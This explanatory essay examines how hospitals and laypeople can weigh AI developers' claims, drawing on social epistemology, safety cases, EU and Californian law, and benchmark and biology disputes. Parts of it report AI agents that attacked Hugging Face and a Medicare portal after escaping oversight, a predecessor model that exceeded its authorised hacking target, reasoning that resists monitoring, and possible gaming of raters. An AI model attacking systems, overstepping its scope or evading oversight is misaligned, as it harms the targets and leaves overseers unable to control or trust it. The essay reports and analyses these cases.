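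Dunn raises another difficulty with the example of advisers who all think a foreign country is stable, some because its economy is sound and others because its politics are. Their reasons are compatible, so on Lackey's account they form one group belief. But if the economy then collapses, it is unclear whether the group has lost its grounds for that belief. Similarly, some of the developer's managers might think the chatbot safe because it performs well, and others because nurses check the summaries. If the nurses stop checking, the second group no longer has a reason to think it safe, but the company's statement has not changed. The hospital should therefore ask for the managers' reasons as well as the company's claim that the chatbot is safe.

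### What OpenAI knew, and when

A company can take days to learn what its own AI systems have done. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had likely been responsible.

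On the joint acceptance account, OpenAI did not know this on 15 July, because it had taken no such position. On Lackey's account, it did not know either, unless enough of the responsible staff already believed it. On Bird's account, the answer depends on what OpenAI's systems had recorded by then and whether anyone was likely to look. The order of events suggests that any records had not yet reached people who could act on them. But OpenAI reached its conclusion four days after the disclosure, so the evidence may have been fairly easy to find once somebody had a reason to search.

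Suppose a spokesperson had announced on 15 July that none of the company's agents had attacked anyone. She would have been sincere but very probably wrong. On Lackey's account, whether the company's belief would have been justified depends on what its staff *should* have known two days after the attack ended. The account includes no standard for how closely a company ought to watch its agents, so people would need to agree on one before they could judge whether the belief was justified.

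In August, OpenAI learned of a June intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. So for at least a month it could truthfully have said that it knew of no such intrusion. A statement like "we are not aware of any incidents" is weak evidence if the company was unlikely to have noticed one. Two cases don't establish a typical delay, and any average would leave out the incidents nobody discovers. A hospital that receives such a statement should ask what the company monitors and how quickly it would expect to notice a problem.

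### When an expert hasn't checked for herself

A developer's head of safety can't have run every test herself, though a hospital might think it safer to ask her than a spokesperson. People have long disagreed about whether an expert in her position may simply repeat what a colleague has told her.

Lackey thinks that an expert often shouldn't flatly assert something she knows only from isolated, second-hand knowledge. In her example, Matilda is an experienced cancer doctor whose patient Derek's scan results arrive on her day off. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before the appointment, Nancy tells Matilda that Derek has pancreatic cancer but gives no details, and Matilda tells Derek. Lackey accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis. But her knowledge is second-hand, and it is *isolated* because she has almost no other relevant information. Lackey holds that Matilda shouldn't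 flatly assert the diagnosis, because an expert should be able to explain or justify it at least in part.

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject this. They imagine a blood specialist whose laboratory sends her the full data in difficult cases but only the result in straightforward ones. Reviewing the straightforward cases would waste her time, since she would reach the same result, and there seems to be nothing wrong with her telling a patient that he is anaemic from the result alone. They also argue that Lackey's rule has an odd consequence. It would allow Matilda to say, "Nancy knows you have cancer, and if she knows it, it's true", because neither part takes expertise in cancer, but not to say, "You have cancer", which follows from it.

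Their main argument is that science could not work under Lackey's rule. During the pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, gave figures on deaths, variants and vaccines to the public, though he had analysed only a very small proportion of the data. The leader of a large physics project may have to announce an experimental result from one team and a proof from another. She could check both herself, but it would take weeks, and her check would quite likely be less reliable than the teams' own. If such assertions are improper, much of what scientists publish is improper too.

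That seems decisive against a general ban. An AI company divides its work in the same way, and its head of safety could say little if she could report only tests she had run herself. Some critics of Lackey deny that Matilda knows the diagnosis at all. Bird and Hills don't need that claim, and it would make things worse for companies, because their senior staff would then know very little about their own products.

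Even so, a hospital can sometimes expect more. Bird and Hills discuss another of Lackey's examples, in which a negligent NASA manager testifies at a hearing on the Challenger disaster. He just repeats a colleague's one-line explanation that a seal had failed. They agree that the committee could feel cheated, but only because it had invited him to use his expertise on that question. An engineer who mentioned the same failure in passing at a hearing about nuclear reactors would have done nothing wrong. So if the hospital invites the head of safety to a meeting about missing allergies, she should read the test reports beforehand.

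Bird and Hills suggest another reason for discomfort. The manager's credentials show the committee that he is reliable when he uses his technical skill, but not that he is a good judge of which colleagues to believe. So the committee may learn the cause of the disaster from him without *knowing that it knows*. The hospital is in the same position when the head of safety passes on a figure. Her expertise in AI helps the hospital less than some assurance that the company's teams do careful work and that their findings reach her. In the invented company, the safety team's report never reached the managers.

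### Evidence that a method is reliable

The company might try to provide that assurance without explaining how the model works. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends *computational reliabilism*, on which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A reliable system is one that would give true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, which requires more than a good record so far.

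People can't observe this tendency directly, so they need what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as how the developers handled their data and how well the outputs match independent measurements. Others concern scientific practice, such as whether people who understand the subject helped to build the system and whether it draws on established knowledge. The rest are social, and come from researchers trying to replicate the results, arguing over them and deciding how much error to tolerate. For example, after an AI system picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, a critic warned that the drug could expose some patients to other viruses, and the developers' side largely accepted the concern.

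High accuracy can't replace the rest. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. But Durán argues that the network's output couldn't justify believing that someone was a criminal, because the system used no knowledge of crime from psychology, social science or law. He thinks looking inside the network wouldn't help, because justifying an output by the functions that computed it is circular.

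For claim (c), that the chatbot rarely omits an allergy, the company could show that it had tested the chatbot on long records, that clinicians had decided what counted as an omission, and that other hospitals had found similar rates. The hospital would then have to weigh these indicators against one another, for instance if the tests were excellent but no nurse had advised on them. Durán admits that he has no complete answer about how to rank and weigh indicators. He also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. In South Korea and Denmark, for example, only a fraction of the cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement.

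### The human decisions behind a system

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) regard an earlier version of computational reliabilism as essential, but object that it focuses on how engineers design and test a system in the laboratory. They cite a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit images. In clinics, where many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, the system was much less effective, sometimes couldn't read the images at all, and became a burden on the nurses who had to use it.

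Theunissen and Browning's alternative is an *institutional explanation*, an account of the human decisions in a system's design and deployment that gives people reasons to rely on the system. It covers what the designers were trying to achieve, how medical staff shaped the design, where the system is likely to fail, and how the institution will keep checking it. They compare accuracy figures with the consent form a patient signs before surgery. The form reassures patients only because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its long training, certification and oversight.

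A network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows what such an explanation could add. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, and doctors ignored it because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The prediction was accurate because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and so survived more often. A technical explanation would only have identified asthma as the reason for the lower risk, which the doctors already found absurd. They needed someone to tell them that the predictions were based on each patient getting the usual care for their condition. Durán now uses the same case to argue that technical performance and expert knowledge are not enough, so the two views have moved closer together.

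An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which COVID-19 patients would get worse quickly, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew very little. Eight months later, the virus and the patients had changed, doctors knew more, and the original reasons no longer justified using the algorithm without a new test.

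At the hospital, the company would explain which records it intended the chatbot to handle, whether nurses had tried it on a working ward, and when it would repeat its tests. The hospital would also have to explain its own choices, such as who checks the summaries of long records. Nurses could then answer patients' questions about the chatbot. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose doctors pressed her to have more chemotherapy because a system predicted that it would lower her risk. The doctors couldn't tell her how the system's makers had trained it, which cancers it handled best, or when anyone had last evaluated it.

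A company's account of itself may be little more than a reassuring story. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, observe that efforts to encourage trust generally assume that the institution deserves it and that the public has failed to notice. Sometimes people have good reason for distrust. For example, an algorithm widely used by American hospitals to allocate care referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. Describing everyone its makers had consulted would not have made it fairer. An institutional explanation should therefore include facts that could embarrass the company, such as failed tests and advice it rejected.

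### Publishing the goal and how training pursued it

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, write for the public more than for professionals. They want people to be able to judge whether it is right to use an algorithm, and they think explanations of single decisions can't show this. A bank may tell a borrower which fact about her led to a refusal, but not why it judges anyone by that fact. Under *design publicity*, those responsible for a system would publish four things:

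- the goal, and why it is worth pursuing;
- how they translated the goal into something a computer can measure and training can pursue;
- how well the system achieves the goal, and how they tested it;
- evidence that they apply the same system to everyone, with any changes declared.

Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Almost everyone would approve of that goal. But suppose the vendor trained the system simply to maximise the share of correct decisions. The system would treat letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts might well object, but they could do so only if the vendor had published how it translated the goal into a training objective.

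The hospital would learn the most from the translation. Loi and colleagues say that a system's designers and deployers should have the same goal, and that accountability suffers when their goals differ. Here the company wanted a general assistant, while the hospital wants complete summaries. Unless the company gave the model extra training for this task, nothing in its training directly represented the hospital's goal. A good omission rate would then be a lucky by-product of general helpfulness, and the hospital would have to establish it by testing. The fourth item would help with updates, because the company would have to announce that it had replaced the model.

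The three proposals can be used to criticise one another, including in ways their authors don't. The face classifier could have met much of design publicity's standard, with a stated goal, a published measure and 95% accuracy, but on Durán's view its outputs would still not have deserved belief. Loi and colleagues could answer that publication would let critics make this objection, and that a reliable system may serve a goal nobody should pursue. Theunissen and Browning's point about consent forms also applies to published figures, since a nurse has to trust whoever produced the figures. Durán could object that a company might consult every nurse on the ward and still build a system that misses allergies.

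These objections mostly show that the proposals address different questions. The hospital should give most weight to Durán's indicators when deciding whether to believe a particular summary, provided the indicators include tests on the hospital's own records. An institutional explanation would help nurses use the chatbot sensibly and recognise when to stop relying on it. Design publicity is the most useful of the three to patients and the wider public, who have no say in choosing the chatbot but may have views about what it should be for.

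None of the three would establish claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim, but a published translation could help the auditors decide what to test. If raters rewarded short answers, for example, the auditors could test whether the model leaves answers incomplete to keep them short.

Preparing such accounts might also change what the company knows. To say how well the chatbot works as hospitals use it, somebody would have to ask the safety team how it handles long records and ask the engineers how many long records hospitals send. That person would probably be the first at the company to realise that many hospitals were using the chatbot in conditions where it often fails.

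## What developers state about their systems, and how the statements have held up

Most large developers publish long documents about their models. These documents mix aims, test results and promises, often on the same page, so a reader such as a hospital choosing a chatbot has to work out which is which. Outsiders have since checked some of the claims, with mixed results.

### From model cards to safety cases

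Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a card summarises a trained model's intended use, how its makers evaluated it, how well it performed and what its limitations are. One of the first examples, for a model that detected smiling faces, took only a page or two. *MetaGAI* cites an analysis of a large number of cards, which found that the evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports that documentation generally contains too much about performance and too little about risk.

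Companies also rarely update the documents when they change a model, even after major changes in capability or training, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). A hospital could therefore read a card that accurately describes an earlier version of the model, one its nurses stopped using months ago.

A *system card* is longer and covers the model as part of a product, including the safeguards around it and the developer's tests for dangerous abilities. Readers can learn what the company measured and found, but not whether it measured the right things. *AI Transparency Atlas* also argues that many system cards are too general to act on and that outside auditors can't understand some of them.

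OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution mainly describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions a model should follow when two people want different things. Publishing such rules gives everyone a standard for judging the model. If a company's rules forbid flattery and its chatbot flatters a user, the user can call that a malfunction and not just a matter of taste. But the rules aren't evidence that the model follows them.

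The newest form of statement is the *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace it to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training, before there is a product to deploy.

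In a safety case for the hospital's chatbot, the developer might argue that the chatbot rarely omits an allergy when summarizing records of up to 40 pages, that the hospital splits longer records, and that nurses check the summaries of patients with known allergies. A critic can then challenge any one of these claims, which is hard to do when the developer says only that the product is safe. The developer cannot establish all three claims alone, because a safety case covers a system "in a given context", and the last two claims are about the hospital.

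A safety case can be flawed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer's staff could easily make the same assumption about a product they are about to release.

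### One model's claims, sorted

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives the main safety findings and refers readers to the system card for details. The table sorts some of the announcement's claims by kind.

| OpenAI's claim about Astra | Kind | Could an outsider repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is to build models that reliably stay within their authorised scope | Intention | No, though outsiders can see whether the models' conduct fits it |
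| The settings used for one reasoning test were not chosen to target that test | Intention | No, though outsiders can try the same settings on other tasks |
| It scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | Test result | Yes: researchers can get the questions and pay for access to the model |
| It scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games | Test result | Yes, for the organisation that holds the non-public games |
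| It never went beyond the authorised target in a hacking test, where its predecessor did so 48% of the time | Test result | No: OpenAI built the test, and ran the predecessor without the safeguards that customers get |
| It gave false information in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, against 12.2% for its predecessor | Test result | No, though an outsider could build a similar test |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor because it has more control over what it writes and needs fewer written steps | Inner workings | No: outsiders don't see the full reasoning |
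| It still appears to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require | Inner workings | No, for the same reason |

Nearly everything in the announcement is a test result, and very little concerns the inside of the model. The ability tests are the easiest for outsiders to repeat. The conduct tests matter more to someone worried about claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim, but most of them are OpenAI's own.

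A report of a 0% rate should also give the number of attempts. If Astra stayed within its target in all of 100 attempts, for example, its true rate of going beyond the target could still be about 3%.

The least flattering claim in the table, OpenAI's report that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, may also be the most believable. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting this, so it probably wouldn't have done so unless its tests had shown it. Its explanation of the change could still be wrong, and outsiders can't test that explanation because it is about Astra's inner workings.

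OpenAI's announcement opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But in the announcement's own table of results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and by 65.0% to 57.2% on an exam called Humanity's Last Exam. Astra leads in most of the other rows. OpenAI deserves credit for printing the rows it lost, but someone who read only the first sentence would not know that the results were mixed.

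### What the law requires, and what a false statement costs

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to disclose. One, in Article 13, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it is, how they tested that accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect it. A developer that knew its chatbot did worse on long records would have to tell a hospital using it.

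But a tool that only summarises notes may well not count as high-risk, and the duty hasn't started. A July 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 53 covers the general-purpose models behind such systems and has applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must write technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limitations to businesses that build the model into their own systems. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or for giving misleading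 information when the Commission requests it.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how the company manages them, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances, so a company could still be liable for a false statement its managers believed if they had never read their safety team's report.

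However, the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A claim like "Our chatbot rarely omits a drug allergy" falls well outside that definition, so a hospital misled by it would have to rely on its contract and on ordinary false advertising law.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, under the Californian law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check what the companies say. They add that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which suggests that the law has so far relied more on trust than on verification. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the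 technology industry weakened the bill before it passed.

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A false statement can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Nobody could previously enforce a developer's promises about procedure, but a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty in California. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released to the public, but only "in some cases" to models used solely inside the company.

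That limit matters because the first big legal test concerns models that OpenAI hadn't released. On 16 November 2026, California sued the company over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The case rests on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

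If responsible staff saw the signs and ignored them, then on Lackey's account of group belief OpenAI may have been lying about its oversight. If they missed the signs, the company was sincere and perhaps negligent. An outsider can't tell which from its public statements, but the state may find out through the investigative subpoena it served on OpenAI at the end of September. No court has yet tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

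### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers tell the public, whether or not a law requires it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, worth one point each, about how it built its flagship model, how the model works and what happens after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

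The average transparency score was 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. In the first edition in 2023, the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

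Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. For 2025, the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. The differences between companies are more informative than the trend, since IBM and xAI faced the same questions in the same year. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to care about it.

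Customers may also affect how open developers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell only to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, and earned around five times as many points on average on questions about how they built their models. This is probably because business customers ask such questions before they sign a contract, which should encourage a hospital to ask them too.

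The index counts disclosures and doesn't test whether they are true, so a company could earn a point with a false answer. It also scores one model per company, and the 2025 edition covered OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### A benchmark score that held and a comparison that didn't

OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. The test puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports the same 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but also a score of 62.7%.

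The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies so that every model is tested under the same conditions. Astra's score there ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort testers set. With OpenAI's memory features, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

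Astra's 99.9% held up, but OpenAI's comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, held up much less well. OpenAI's table of results listed Sol at 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement discloses that Astra ran with different settings, but The Next Web admits that its own first report repeated the comparison without the footnote.

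On the standard harness, the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. For the other harness, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a rough idea of what Sol could do with similar memory features. If those features tripled its 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23% against Astra's 99.9%. Astra is far ahead either way, so readers who concluded that it was much better were right, though the gap they saw was probably bigger than either harness would have shown.

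Neither harness suits every purpose. A customer who will use OpenAI's memory features may care more about the 99.9% figure. The hospital would have to find out which setup resembles its own, because its software determines how much of a patient's record the chatbot can still see when it writes the summary.

Developers sometimes do the checking themselves. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of two coding benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which companies had long competed. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems it audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The scores companies had published may have been accurate but still a poor guide to how well the models could program.

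### Three claims about biology

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. About 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 enzymes of one type over 21 hours, and one agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

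Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon objected that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years, had regularly used Claude for the last three, and had shared drafts and unpublished findings with it. His objection affects the announcement's several claims differently.

Nobody disputes that the pattern exists, and Mestre's work supports it, since his group had found the same thing. The discovery's novelty is more doubtful. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023, and his group had noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement. A bioengineer in California said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic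 replied that it was not aware of any *published* work describing the system, which can be true even if specialists already knew about it.

The word "autonomously" is also disputed. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and a general instruction. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, told CNN that people at the top of their fields had guided the agents (report carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre suspects that prior knowledge and human direction contributed more than the word implies. Someone with the full prompts and the agents' logs could assess this.

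Mestre also suggested that Anthropic might have trained Claude on his material. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. People outside the company currently have only its word for this. Mestre says he can't show otherwise, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

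In November, Anthropic made a second claim, reporting that Claude had helped to show that bacteria and viruses can make *vaults*, hollow protein structures of unknown function that biologists had already found in animal and plant cells. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) says that Claude searched a database of 15 billion predicted proteins and helped to choose 44 genes, which the researchers put into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes yielded proteins the researchers could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, whose shape they confirmed with electron microscopes.

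Outside biologists were fairly positive about this result, which had not yet been peer reviewed. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Edward Marcotte says the search results were unsurprising given earlier research, and the real advance was showing in the laboratory that the particles form. Yuzhen Ye thinks the work owed at least as much to conventional experiments as to AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to say how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's money. Mestre, who had been using Claude to write a program that models how such proteins assemble, called this coincidence suspicious too, and Anthropic again denied any connection.

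The third claim held up best. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reports that two of its models designed small proteins meant to stick to 15 chosen targets. Over 20% of the designs worked, with success rates ranging from zero to 90% depending on the target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical for the field. Two other firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they stuck, and Adaptyv Bio has published its own account of the work. Anthropic also shared the prompt it gave the models, so outsiders can judge how much help they got.

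Anthropic chose the arrangement, and Adaptyv Bio argues in the same account that AI needs automated laboratories, the kind of service it offers. Still, whether a protein binds to its target is a matter of fact, and someone other than the developer checked. But the comparison with the rest of the field comes from Anthropic.

### Why the record can't give an error rate

In most of these cases, the measurement held up, and the dispute was over the words used to describe it, such as "saturates", "novel" and "autonomously". The hospital therefore has reason to pay more attention to a number and the conditions under which it was measured than to the developer's description of it. These cases don't show how often developers' statements are false.

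Witte's *Software Documentation and the 'AI Black Box'* examined a developer's documentation more systematically, testing OpenAI's claims about its GPT models by running experiments on them with varied prompts and settings. Witte found the documentation sparse and inaccurate. That judgement covers the documentation as a whole, but a hospital would need to know which statements failed, since a wrong accuracy figure matters much more to it than a wrong description of a rarely used setting.

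Public disputes can't show how often developers' statements are false, because people don't choose at random which claims to check. Suppose a company makes 200 checkable statements and 20 of them are false. Outsiders look hardest at claims that seem suspicious, so they check half of the false ones (10) and a tenth of the true ones (18). About 36% of the checked statements will be false, compared with 10% of all the statements. News coverage probably exaggerates the difference further, because journalists seldom report that a claim turned out to be true.

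The bias can also favour developers. A company is more willing to arrange a test it expects to pass, so a record made up only of checks that companies organised would look too good. A statement that nobody outside the company can check, such as claim (d), never enters the record. Developers could therefore be much less reliable about what happens inside their models than about benchmark scores, and a list of public disputes would not show the difference.

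For a fairer estimate, someone could list every factual claim in a system card and check a random sample. If all 30 claims in a sample held, probably fewer than 10% of the claims in the card would be false. The checker would need the developer's internal records for many of the sampled claims. Some would still be impossible to settle, and the checker would have to report how many, because replacing them with claims that are easier to check would bring back the original bias.

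## How people without expertise can judge developers and auditors

A nurse can't check a random sample of a system card's claims herself, and she may be unable to tell whether someone else has checked them well. She may also read that an outside critic thinks the company is wrong. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson, or *novice*, can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without first becoming an expert.

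### Who counts as an expert

According to Goldman, an expert has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and has the skill to answer new questions about it correctly. A person with a great reputation may have neither. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* also describes a different approach, which defines an expert as someone who can help laypeople find things out.

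In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority. An expert has to meet an absolute standard, but an authority only has to be much better placed to know than the person who asks. A hospital technician who knows that the software cuts off long records is an authority for the nurse on that subject, even if he knows little about AI.

Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman thinks this overlooks what a layperson can find out about the expert. If your eyes were closed and somebody nearby called out the make and colour of each passing car, you would probably believe him until you opened your eyes and saw that he was wearing a blindfold. You wouldn't need to know anything about cars to notice the blindfold.

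### Four kinds of evidence in one dispute

Suppose the company reports that its chatbot omitted a recorded allergy from 20 of 5,000 summaries, or 0.4%. A university researcher replies that the rate is 4% for records longer than 40 pages, and the company calls her test flawed. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help the nurse decide which side to believe: the arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two sides, the two sides' interests and biases, and their track records. This section discusses agreement last because it needs a calculation.

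The nurse can follow only some of the arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot judge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can. Whether the researcher's statistical method suits rare events is esoteric for the nurse. But she can see that the two figures concern different records, so both may be correct. She can also notice whether each side answers the other. If the researcher meets every objection while the company only repeats its 0.4% figure, that is some evidence that the researcher knows the subject better. Quick, polished replies are much weaker evidence, because a company can pay for them.

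Degrees and accreditation record other experts' judgment that the holder is competent. A layperson can look them up, but they help only if the awarding body tested the right skills. The word "auditor" can also suggest more than an organisation claims for itself. METR, a nonprofit, is one of the best-known outside evaluators of advanced AI models. Yet the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never intended to claim that it had audited anything.

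Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs. Still, when 95% of company-sponsored reports avoid unfavourable conclusions, a reader learns little from one more that does. The nurse should ask about the researcher's interests too, since she might advise a rival company or need a striking result for her next grant. A bias shared by a whole field, such as exaggerating the evidence to attract funding, is much harder to detect.

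Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only experts can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if novices can't say what. The hospital could test the company and the researcher this way by asking each to predict how many allergies will be missing from its next 300 summaries of long records, then counting the omissions itself. If the company thinks its 0.4% applies to long records as well, it should expect about one omission, while the researcher should expect about twelve.

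It can take expertise to use even this evidence well. A nurse, for example, would find it hard to judge whether a company's skill at predicting benchmark scores has any bearing on omissions. Lange suggests warning signs that are easier to apply. They are meant for people deciding whether to defer to an AI system, but they work just as well for judging companies and auditors. A person has reason to reconsider deferring to an authority if the question lies outside the area where it has proved reliable, if it keeps making mistakes, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if the person knows something it probably didn't consider, such as a department's paper allergy forms.

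### Ten experts and one system card

Anyone can count how many experts agree, but their agreement adds little evidence when they all rely on the same source. If ten specialists tell journalists that the chatbot rarely omits an allergy, and all ten got this from the company's system card, the nurse learns hardly more from them than she would by reading the card herself.

Goldman uses probability to show why. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two people's each asserting it. The weight of their agreement is the ratio

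P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The last fraction compares how likely the second person is to agree with the first when H is true and when it is false. If the second person repeats whatever the first one says, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence for H. The fraction is also 1 for someone who agrees only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether or not H is true.

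Suppose the nurse starts out 50% confident in the claim. She thinks the company would print it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.45 if it were false, so the card has a likelihood ratio of 2. The third row of the table covers specialists who check the card superficially. Each would endorse it with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.85 if the claim were false.

| What the nurse has to go on | Combined ratio | Her confidence |
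|---|---|---|
| The system card alone | 2 | 67% |
| The card, and ten specialists who repeat it | 2 | 67% |
| The card, and ten specialists who check it superficially | 3.5 | 78% |
| The card, and one specialist with a separate test as informative as the card | 4 | 80% |
| The card, and ten specialists with a separate test each | 2,048 | over 99.9% |

Ten superficial checks are worth slightly less than one new test. The last row is too optimistic for real experts, because it assumes the ten tests share no faults. Goldman points out that people in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced one another.

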